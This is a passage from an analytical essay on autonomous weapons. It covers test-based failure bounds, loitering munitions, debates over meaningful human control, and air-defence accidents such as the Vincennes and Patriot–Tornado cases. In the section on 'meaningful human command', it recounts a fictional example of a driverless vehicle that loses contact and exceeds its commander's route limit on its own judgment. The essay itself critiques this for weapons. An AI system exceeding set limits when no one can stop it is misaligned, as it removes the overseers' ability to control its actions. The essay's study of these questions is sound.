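(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

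Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, 3,000 trials would all succeed less than one time in 20.

Whether an error rate of 0.1 percent is acceptable depends on how many chances the weapon has to fail. Suppose that a munition's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a missile launcher, and that the munition flies over 500 civilian vehicles on a mission. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. To show that the error rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without an error. They could run that many in a simulation, but it would include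 only the conditions that its designers had thought of.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose all 3,000 trials took place in summer, and 5 percent of real missions will be in snow. The trials then give no bound on the failure rate in snow. In the worst case, the weapon fails on every mission in snow, and its overall failure rate could be about 5.1 percent, roughly 50 times the figure in the test report.

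Testers could hold 5 percent of the 3,000 trials in snow, but 150 trials without a failure would only rule out failure rates in snow above about 2 percent. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as snow, smoke, dusk and camouflage nets, produce 1,024 combinations, so 3,000 trials provide about three for each. Three trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 percent.

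If engineers understand how the software works, they may have good grounds for believing that smoke affects it the same way at dusk as at noon. A few trials can then cover many combinations of conditions. With opaque software, engineers have weaker grounds for this, so they learn less from the same number of trials.

The bound on the failure rate also depends on three other assumptions, and each can fail. It assumes that the trials are independent, but 3,000 flights over the same 30 vehicles are not 3,000 independent trials. It assumes that the software stays the same, so the old record no longer strictly applies after retraining. It also assumes that the weapon will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in the trials, but an enemy will look for the worst condition. If a weapon fails in only one situation in 1,000, but the enemy learns to create that situation at will, the enemy can make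 the weapon fail every time.

### Loitering munitions

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired by 2023. Most manufacturers say an operator must approve each strike, but Bode and Watts argue that these munitions still make it less certain where, when and against whom their users will apply force.

The munitions for attacking people or armoured vehicles can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of five to 50 kilometres. A circle with a radius of five kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, and one with a radius of 50 kilometres covers about 7,850, roughly three times the area of Luxembourg. Operators can restrict the search to a much smaller area, but the longer the munition flies, the more that area can change. A road that was empty at launch may be full of people leaving a market three hours later.

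Bode and Watts compare loitering munitions with inaccurate explosive weapons because nobody knows at launch exactly where the warhead will land. A loitering munition can hit a single vehicle, but precision describes how close it comes to the object it attacks, and the operator may not know at launch which object that will be.

Bode and Watts's comparison is much stronger for a munition that attacks by itself than for one that waits for approval, since an operator who must approve the strike has a chance to see the target first. They reply that the operator may be a frightened soldier near the front who accepts the software's suggestion without checking it enough. They also think many of these munitions have a "latent" ability to attack without approval, which an army could start using. Their evidence for this comes largely from manufacturers' advertising, which may exaggerate what the product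 can do.

Unforeseen surroundings are a greater problem now that the targets have changed. The early Harpy attacked radars, which are rarely civilian. Of the 24 munitions in the catalogue, 14 have profiles for attacking people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in towns and cities. Unlike a radar, a soldier can surrender after the munition detects him but before it strikes.

Unpredictable software seems to have been the smallest source of uncertainty about these weapons in 2023. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. The others were hard to predict mainly because they moved, waited and searched. A ban on machine learning would have left most of that uncertainty, which is presumably why Bode and Watts also want limits on how long and how far such weapons may search.

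The count is probably out of date, since target lock has become common in Ukraine. Loitering munitions have also spread. Wired-Gov's *Clear Warning* (2026) describes the Iran war, which began in February 2026, as the first major war between states in which both sides used loitering munitions and other drones from the start.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

People often cite the Kargu-2 as the first autonomous weapon to hunt people. It is a small four-rotor helicopter that carries up to 1.3 kilograms of explosive. According to The Signal's *Terminators*, Libyan government forces sent Kargu-2s to track, target and kill suspected supporters of the rebel general Khalifa Haftar in March 2020.

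The claim comes from a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. Bode and Watts write, more cautiously, that the report "suggests" Kargu-2s may have been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" with the operator.

Those words describe the munitions' setup, and they fit at least three situations. The operator may have chosen the target and used target lock, which many Ukrainian drones have. The operator may have chosen only an area and let the munition find people in it. Or the operator may have kept a link to the munition and approved each strike, even though the munition could attack without the link. The munition would have been acting as an autonomous weapon only in the second situation, where it searched for its own targets.

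The panel gave reason to suspect that someone used an autonomous weapon against people in Libya, but its statement about programming did not establish that a Kargu-2 selected a person by itself, or that it killed anyone in doing so. Two years later, Bode and Watts still wrote that loitering munitions appeared to have only latent autonomous targeting abilities, and that it was unclear whether anyone had used even the Harpy in an autonomous mode. The Libyan case also does not show how reliable such weapons are, since that would require knowing how many munitions the forces launched and how many attacked the wrong thing.

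### Soldiers and ordinary weapons

A sceptic could say that war has always been unpredictable. Shells miss, missiles fail to explode, and frightened soldiers shoot at imagined threats. If armies accept all this, it seems odd to object to a drone because nobody can predict exactly what it will do.

Ordinary weapons are a weak comparison for autonomous ones because they mostly fail in ways that armies know. A gunner cannot say where the next shell will land, but after thousands of shots she knows how widely they scatter around her target, so she can calculate the risk. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* notes that testing and field experience can give some certainty about a weapon's reliability. In a UNIDIR statement, Holland Michel said that all complex weapons fail, but that the failures of autonomous ones are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". In *Known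 Unknowns* (2021), he calls these failures "known unknowns" because people can be sure that some failure will happen without knowing what it will be.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that hardware and software still limit the range of things an autonomous weapon can do. A Kargu-2 with a faulty program might attack the wrong person, but it cannot sink a ship or fly to another continent. The gunner's advantage in predicting what a weapon will do is also smaller with a new missile whose software nobody outside the factory has seen.

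Soldiers are a better comparison because they misidentify people, and some commit atrocities, as Scharre acknowledges. An organisation can also make a terrible mistake without any autonomous weapon. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed* describes a strike on a school that an American intelligence database had wrongly listed as a military facility for at least a decade. Better software for choosing among the listed targets would not have corrected that error.

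People understand human mistakes better than a machine's. An officer knows that tired soldiers are careless and that soldiers who have just lost a friend may be too quick to fire, so she can rest them or move them back. She has no similar experience of a neural network. This is an advantage of using human soldiers, though it depends on officers acting on what they know.

Wood and Rebera argue that people also notice things that no rulebook contains. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason to spare him. They add that if human judgment could be written down as rules, engineers would probably have programmed it already. This argument is weak because engineers keep automating tasks that earlier engineers could not. People can also overrate soldiers, as the 2022 crossing into North Korea showed.

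Their example of an object-recognition program is a stronger argument for keeping a person involved. Suppose the program wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. If it only advises a guard, he can look at the video, see that the man has no weapon and do nothing, but an autonomous weapon controlled by the same program could attack him. The guard can catch some of the program's errors even if he is no more accurate than the program, as long as he makes different mistakes.

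Wood and Rebera also hope that commanders with good judgment can use opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about what the systems do. This is plausible for the guard, who exercises his judgment after seeing the program's answer. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge before it acts, and Wood and Rebera warn that users may not know which mistakes an opaque system could make. Good judgment might then lead her to keep the weapon away from people altogether.

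An autonomous weapon does not have to be perfect to be worth using. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* predicts that automation will reduce some human errors and introduce new kinds. If a weapon attacked half as many civilians as human soldiers would in the same place, there would be a strong case for using it, even if its mistakes were strange. But someone would have to show that it performs this well in a real war, with an enemy trying to deceive it, and a clean record on a test range is not enough to show that.

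### Weighing the risk

A munition whose program is poorly understood is much less dangerous over empty sea than over a town. Blanchard and colleagues therefore propose judging a weapon's predictability together with the harm it could do. They think even a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual effects were negligible. They also doubt that the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could rest on a clear line, because predictability is a matter of degree.

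In a method adapted from climate science, the size of the risk from an autonomous weapon depends on four things. *Hazard* is the source of harm, such as the warhead, the weapon's range or software that changes as it learns. *Exposure* is who and what the weapon could reach. *Vulnerability* is what makes those people or things easy to harm. *Response* covers the measures that reduce the risk, such as a time limit, a boundary the weapon may not cross or a remote off switch.

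For a munition over a town, the hazard might be a small warhead and a six-hour flight, and the exposure might be 20,000 residents, some of them especially vulnerable because they are too old or ill to leave. An army could reduce the danger from all three kinds of unpredictability by cutting the flight to 20 minutes and keeping the munition to one industrial street, even if no one understood the software any better. But software also enforces those limits, and a fault like the one in the officer's clock could remove them. Blanchard and colleagues allow for such connections, including "cascading" ones, in which one problem sets off another.

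They also ask how good the evidence behind an estimate is, and they call this evidence background knowledge. Two manufacturers may both claim a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If one bases its figure on 3,000 varied field trials and the other on an engineer's guess, a buyer should not treat the two figures as equally reliable.

The method helps people compare weapons and find missing safeguards, but it defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and nobody can estimate the likelihood of a failure that nobody has imagined. Assessors can still estimate severity, because a weapon's fuel, range and warhead limit the damage it can do. For opaque software in a new place, the severity estimate is probably safer to rely on.

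Somebody must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues would leave this to a forum of many different groups, and admit that it is hard to say whose tolerance should count. An army may accept a 2 percent chance of hitting the wrong vehicle because the munition protects its own soldiers. The people driving the other vehicles would get none of that protection, and they are unlikely to have a say in the limit the army sets.

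## Meaningful human control

Besides limits on the risk from autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* credits the phrase to Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons. When states first discussed autonomous weapons under the UN weapons convention in May 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*.

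Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars critical of autonomous weapons, point out that the phrase "meaningful human control" avoids the older dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. This is partly why the phrase is useful to diplomats, but they still have to agree on what makes control meaningful. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* finds no consensus on the threshold.

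Roff and Moyes (2016) start from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. The first is that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is going on, does not have substantive control.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) illustrates the second premise with a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets. People in this debate mostly agree that this is not meaningful control, but they disagree about what the person would need to have it.

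### What the person would need

Article 36 first set out three requirements for meaningful human control in a 2013 paper on British policy. The operator and planners must have adequate *information* about the target area, why an object has been identified as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack through a positive *action*. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must have *accountability* for the result.

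ICRAC proposed a stricter list of requirements in 2014. A commander would need complete, up-to-date knowledge of the target area and would have to notice and respond to any changes since the attack was planned. Someone would have to take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate about the target, and there would have to be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Horowitz and Scharre object that people have attacked places they could not fully see since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. They propose three conditions of their own:

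1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

Horowitz and Scharre derived these conditions from the way people control weapons already in use. They did so because states are unlikely to accept a definition that bans weapons they use without controversy. But a standard based on existing practice will rarely reveal that people have too little control over a weapon many countries already own.

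Roff and Moyes list four elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that an operator can find out why it acted as it did. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will work. A person must start the process while that information is still current, and there must be a way to intervene in time. People must also be accountable to a certain standard.

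Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow another machine to intervene. If that machine stops the weapon before anyone could notice a fault, people control the intervention only to the extent that they can predict what the machine will do.

They are stricter about where control must lie. They want a person to exercise legal judgment over each attack at the tactical level, where soldiers carry out particular engagements. A general's orders for the whole campaign would not be enough.

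Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and one of ICRAC's founders, instead ranks weapons by how the person and the machine share the decision. He distinguishes five levels of supervision:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
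4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey prefers level one and would accept level two only if the person deliberates. Schwarz explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that Sharkey bases this view on a psychological distinction between slow, deliberative reasoning and the automatic reasoning people use for routine tasks. Automatic reasoning ignores ambiguity and missing evidence, and people who work with computers easily fall into it. A person who only has to approve the machine's choice is therefore likely to approve too readily.

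The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract account in 2018, with two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons, including reasons not to attack. It meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or using it understands what it can do and can properly answer for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls during the attack. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) explains that the account draws on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

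The United States uses a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise judgment entirely before the launch. If she studies the area, concludes that an attack would be lawful and fires a weapon that nobody can recall, she may have fully met the US standard but would have failed to meet ICRAC's list. In practice, the two standards are closer than their wording suggests, because the US directive also calls for safety features in hardware and software, realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits, protection against tampering, and training. All of these would help an operator control the weapon as well as judge when to use it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that the UN's expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human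 judgement and control".

### Four cases

A ship's gun in automatic mode meets the conditions of Horowitz and Scharre, who had such guns in mind. The crew sets the rules for engaging targets, decides when to activate the gun and watches it so that they can turn it off if necessary. Roff and Moyes would probably allow it too, if the crew has good information about what is around the ship. The gun fails ICRAC's test because nobody deliberates about each target. It is at Sharkey's level four if the crew has time to veto a shot, and at level five otherwise.

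The gun does badly on tracking. It responds to the crew's reason for shooting, which is that something fast is coming towards the ship, but not to a strong reason for holding fire, such as the target being friendly. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that guns of this kind also destroy friendly targets that fit a profile of features such as speed and angle of approach. The crew has to prevent this by switching the gun off in time.

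A sentry gun that needs a guard's approval to fire is at level three, and each shot follows a positive human action, as Article 36 wanted. How much control the guard has depends on what he can see and how long he has. A guard whose screen shows only a warm outline, the word "intruder" and a button has little more control than the person with the light bulb. Another guard, who can zoom in, speak to the intruder and wait for an answer, may learn that the intruder wants to surrender, and the gun and guard together then respond to a reason that the gun alone would have missed. Both guards could be using the same model of gun, so an inspector who examined only the gun could not tell which of them had meaningful control.

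A munition that searches a wide area for radars is at level five. Roff and Moyes argue that commanders are less able to predict the outcome when the weapon is less predictable, the surroundings more complex, the area wider and the time longer. They would also forbid a weapon to go from one attack to the next without a human order. But they admit that the law does not specify how far apart the targets of a single attack may be or how long it may last. A commander could therefore describe a six-hour hunt across a whole province as one attack. Roff and Moyes fear that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of "attack" in this way, and they want a requirement of meaningful human control partly to prevent it.

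Horowitz and Scharre's conditions could allow the same munition, because they permit weapons that nobody can recall as long as trained operators understand how the weapon behaves in the circumstances where they use it. An officer might know enough to launch it over desert that contains only enemy air defences, but not over the edge of a town. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the munition could meet the tracing condition, because the officer who launched it understands it and can answer for the attack. It could still fail the tracking condition, because it cannot take into account a clinic that stands beside a radar. The officer may then have to answer for an attack that she would never have ordered.

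The fourth case is software that proposes targets for people to approve, which need not involve an autonomous weapon. Schwarz describes ATLAS, a US Army programme that aims to help ground vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software presents a list of "objects of interest" and the operator chooses among them, which puts ATLAS at Sharkey's level two. Project Maven, which the Pentagon has run since 2017, also looks for possible targets, in drone footage.

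The best-known allegations about such software concern Israel's use of it in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

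At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Besides being too quick, the check the officers described would miss a man who had been given a militant's old phone, though it would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake.

In both accounts a person approved the attacks, so either would satisfy a rule that required only human approval. The accounts differ over what that person knew and did. If the officers' account is accurate, they had far less information than Article 36 or Horowitz and Scharre require, whereas the analysts in the military's account may have had enough. Outsiders would need records of the checks to tell which account is accurate.

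### The dilemma of unforeseen threats

All these versions have trouble with a threat that nobody expected. The problem can be set out in five steps:

1. If people cannot correct a weapon in time, they have to control it beforehand, by deciding what it may attack and how.
2. They can do this well only for situations that they have foreseen.
3. If they restrict the weapon to those situations, they cannot count on it to stop an unforeseen threat.
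4. If they leave it free to respond to unforeseen threats, they are less able to predict what it will do.
5. Therefore, when there is no time for correction, they can prepare the weapon for surprises only by giving up some control over it.

A ship's crew might set its gun to engage anything that approaches faster than 200 metres per second. If the enemy sends a drone at 40 metres per second, the gun will not fire. The crew could lower the limit to 30, but then the gun would also fire at a rescue helicopter. More advanced software might distinguish drones from helicopters, but that would only address a threat the crew already knew about. To respond to threats nobody has anticipated, the software would have to identify hostile behaviour without a rule from the crew, and the crew could not know in advance what it would classify as hostile.

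The fourth step is a matter of degree, and the dilemma can be partly avoided. According to *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022), commanders of ships with the Aegis air defence system, which can track and engage more than 100 targets at once, can choose different settings for different anticipated threats. They can let the system act alone against one type and require human approval for another. The crew in the example could likewise leave the gun in automatic mode for fast objects and look at slow ones themselves, since a slow drone gives them time to think. This doesn't solve the problem of threats that are both unforeseen and fast, which are fewer but probably the most dangerous.

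The same dilemma applies to tracking and tracing. A weapon that responded to more human reasons, such as the presence of a clinic or a raised white flag, would do better on tracking but would need more complex software. Schwarz, citing Holland Michel, describes a trade-off between how well such systems perform and how well people can understand them. As tracking improves, it may become harder to find someone who understands the weapon well enough to answer for it, as tracing requires.

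### Limits on target, place and time

Limiting the area and time in which a munition can operate can make it less dangerous, even if it is poorly understood. These limits also fit Roff and Moyes's view that information about place and time is vital for control. An officer who confines a munition to one valley for 20 minutes only needs to know what will be in the valley during that time.

The drawback, as expected from the dilemma, is that the munition cannot follow the enemy's launcher if the launcher drives out of the valley after ten minutes. This is often worth accepting, because the officer can launch another munition but cannot undo an attack on the wrong vehicle. A ship with a missile a few seconds away has no second chance, which may be why people accept much looser control over ships' guns.

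Davidovic questions whether it matters morally that a person picks out each target. She compares an operator who attacks someone in known enemy territory, because that person is wearing an enemy uniform, carrying a rocket launcher and approaching a friendly base, with a base defence that attacks anyone who meets the same description. If the information is equally good, she sees no moral difference between choosing one person and describing a group.

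Her condition about the information matters because the operator has seen this man, on this day, while whoever wrote the description had to guess who else might fit it, such as a man carrying the launcher to the gate to hand it over. The two decisions might be based on equally good information in a small area over a few minutes, but this becomes less likely as both grow.

### Planning and certification

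Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studies military targeting, looks for control in the whole process of planning and command, not only in the last person to act. Schraagen draws on her work to describe targeting as a methodical process that may involve hundreds of people over months. The pilot who bombs a building may have had no part in choosing it as a target, so a test applied only to the pilot would miss most of the human judgment. The Modern War Institute article would also include the earlier judgments that developers build into the weapon.

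This account accurately describes attacks on bridges and buildings. It fits unexpected threats less well, because the people who spent months planning did not plan for them. It also conflicts with Roff and Moyes's demand for control at the tactical level. When many people share control, each may assume that somebody else has checked.

The roboticist Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, gives an example in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In 1994, American F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know this. The process as a whole was out of control even though people made every decision,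 and one government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

Cummings concludes that control during an attack is often a poor safeguard, since people under time pressure overlook information and even an attentive person needs about half a second to react. She would replace meaningful human control with two layers of "meaningful human certification". In the first, people certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. In the second, the weapon must demonstrably identify and engage such targets better than people can.

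The Tomahawk cruise missile passes her test for fixed, well-mapped targets, which it can hit precisely from more than 1,000 miles away. But its accuracy does not protect against an error in the first layer. In 1999 an American satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The bomb hit the location it was given, but faulty maps and a review that missed the mistake had led people to send it there instead of to the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away.

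Cummings wrote in 2019 that no weapon relying on machine learning could pass certification for use against moving or unexpected targets, because computer vision failed too easily on unfamiliar scenes. Vision software has improved since then, so a weapon might now outperform human pilots in some trials. If pilots misidentify one target in 200, about 600 independent trials without an error would be good evidence that the weapon does better, but only in conditions like those of the trials. Cummings acknowledges that engineers do not know how to test such systems for unforeseen conditions. Certification is valuable because it can keep bad weapons out of service, but it therefore faces the same dilemma as other controls exercised in advance.

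### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by not trying to predict what the machine will do. They propose "meaningful human command", a term from an earlier paper by Devitt. They base it on *mission command*, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and how much risk to accept, and leaves them to work out how. In their proposal, the subordinate could be a machine. Designers and officers would shape its decisions through constraints and preferences, and it would be free to act within the commander's intent.

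They expect such a machine to keep working under jamming and to act faster than one that waits for a person.

In one fictional example, a driverless vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes. She chooses the second, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and orders it to consult her if a change of route will add more than 5 percent to the journey. Dust on the track slows it, adding 2 to 3 percent, so it carries on and informs her. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because she wanted the soldier saved, and she approves when she hears about it later.

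The vehicle responded sensibly to an obstacle that nobody had foreseen, but it did so by exceeding a limit when nobody could stop it. For an ambulance, this meant a slightly longer drive. If a munition lost its link and left the permitted area because its software determined that the commander's intent justified it, it would be doing what the limit was meant to prevent. A commander could make some limits absolute, but the munition would then be unable to respond to a surprise in any way that required crossing them.

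Human subordinates can interpret an order loosely because they share training, culture and a sense of what their commander would never want. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines in the same way. They cite an assessment in which the answer to whether machines can understand a commander's intent or show disciplined initiative is "yes and no". Their proposal therefore seems better suited to carrying supplies and evacuating casualties than to choosing whom to attack.

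### Whether the judgment is the person's own

Schwarz argues that when software selects and ranks what an operator sees and sets the pace, it also shapes the judgment that is supposed to govern it. She therefore objects to how most of these proposals treat the weapon as a tool that a person uses after forming a judgment independently of it.

Her first reason is automation bias. Training might reduce it, but frequent software updates make it hard for operators to learn how the system behaves. Her second reason is that operators do not know what the software has left out. It uses only recorded data, and relationships such as friendship or enmity are hard to record. Finally, the software is fast, and a prediction that somebody is a threat makes waiting seem risky.

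Schwarz relies on the same philosophers as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. For Fischer and Ravizza, a person is responsible for a decision only if they own the process that produced it. If the software did most of the selecting, Schwarz doubts that the decision is the operator's own, even if the operator had the final say. She still thinks meaningful human control is a useful legal concept, because it secures a minimum of human involvement and counters the idea that full autonomy is inevitable.

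One objection is that officers have always relied on maps, radar screens and other people's reports, which also leave things out. Schwarz answers that an operator usually knows something about the commander who gives an order, including his training and prejudices, and can allow for them. That difference may shrink as operators gain experience with a particular system, as long as its makers do not keep changing it. Her evidence, which comes mostly from general research on people and computers, shows that the danger is real, but not how much judgment a well-trained operator with enough time would lose.

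Davidovic argues that adjusting a targeting system during testing makes its operators more likely to accept whatever it suggests. Developers test the system together with its operators, and when the operators reject correct suggestions, the developers look for the cause and change the display. In her example, operators distrust the software whenever a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but is not one. The developers remove the misleading detail, and the operators then rightly agree with the software more often. Each change improves the test results, but the operators may not see a real school bus if one appears.

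Davidovic and Schwarz both think that human control can be an illusion, but Davidovic is more willing to remove the person from the loop. She argues that whether a system works better with a person in the loop is a question of fact. If a person makes the results worse, it is hard to justify keeping them there for safety.

This is a good argument, but "worse" can mean two things. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 950 are real threats and 50 are mistakes. A hurried reviewer rejects 20 of the mistakes but also 95 of the real threats. Wrongful attacks fall from 50 to 30, while 95 threats go unanswered. If the threats are missiles flying at a ship, the reviewer has made the results much worse, since a single missile can sink the ship. If they are suspected militants who pose no immediate danger, the army can investigate the 95 later, and the reviewer has prevented 20 wrongful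 attacks.

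## How human supervision has worked in air defence

For more than 40 years, people in air defence have supervised weapons that can select targets, and they routinely review those targets in a hurry. The first modern close-in guns, including the Phalanx, entered service around 1980. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defences of some kind. Air defence systems have a longer record than any other weapons that can select targets, and several of their mistakes led to detailed inquiries.

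Militaries automated air defence to respond faster. In the Second World War, gunners tracked aircraft by hand, using sights that corrected their aim. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then left less time to respond. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles, which increased navies' concern that their defences reacted too slowly.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control because they work in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions and let a person override them. The best-documented failures involve two larger American systems, Aegis and Patriot, which can also attack aircraft with people on board.

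### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis system, was in the Strait of Hormuz, where the US Navy was protecting oil tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. American captains had reason to fear hesitating, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had observed the aircraft for an hour, and the ship's captain had decided not to fire. After the attack, the navy gave captains more freedom to use force.

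On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military aircraft. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire at 10:51, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board.

Aegis showed an aircraft heading towards the ship at about 450 knots and climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The system could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to. They believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them. They sent several warnings and took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility, although the pilot was probably not listening to the channels they used.

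Nobody has fully explained why the crew thought the aircraft was descending. One account concerns the number that the computer gives each radar track. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then automatically changed this to 4131, the number another American ship was using for it. The old number went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received the altitude of the descending Navy aircraft. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, mentions another possibility, that the crew mistook the shrinking distance to the aircraft for its altitude. In both accounts, the crew misunderstood what accurate figures referred to.

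The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had performed as designed and supplied accurate data. The official inquiries mainly blamed human error, including the effects of stress. They also suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread information that does not fit that expectation. Ding reports that later studies challenged this explanation and put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

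The frigate USS Sides received the same radar data through a link with the Vincennes. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft, and his specialists identified its civilian transponder code at almost the same moment the Vincennes fired. The data were good enough for a correct judgment. But the Sides did not have Aegis and seems to have been outside the skirmish, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether its crew did better because they were calmer or because they had simpler displays.

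Automation bias is a poor explanation for this disaster, because the crew would have had a reason to hold their fire if they had believed the altitude on their screens.

### The Patriot and the British Tornado

The Patriot, a mobile missile system operated by the US Army, has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each attack, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, argues that Safeguard's logic did not suit the lower sky, where there is more clutter and aircraft are much easier to misidentify.

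When the army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. It changed its mind in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for manual operation. According to official figures, the Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the overall figure below 9 percent. There were also reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the army complacent.

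In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight towards the crew. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew believed they were about to be hit and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The rules in force allowed them to fire in self-defence.

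The British board of inquiry found a long list of contributory factors:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, so a descending Tornado could fit them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A reply would have prevented the attack.
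- The Patriot crew had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic.
- The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken account of the Patriot batteries.

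The board also blamed the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. They needed to tell an aircraft from a missile within a minute, and most of the failures on the board's list had removed a way of doing so.

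The inquiry also criticised the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was working without a direct link to headquarters, though a person still decided to fire.

### The second look

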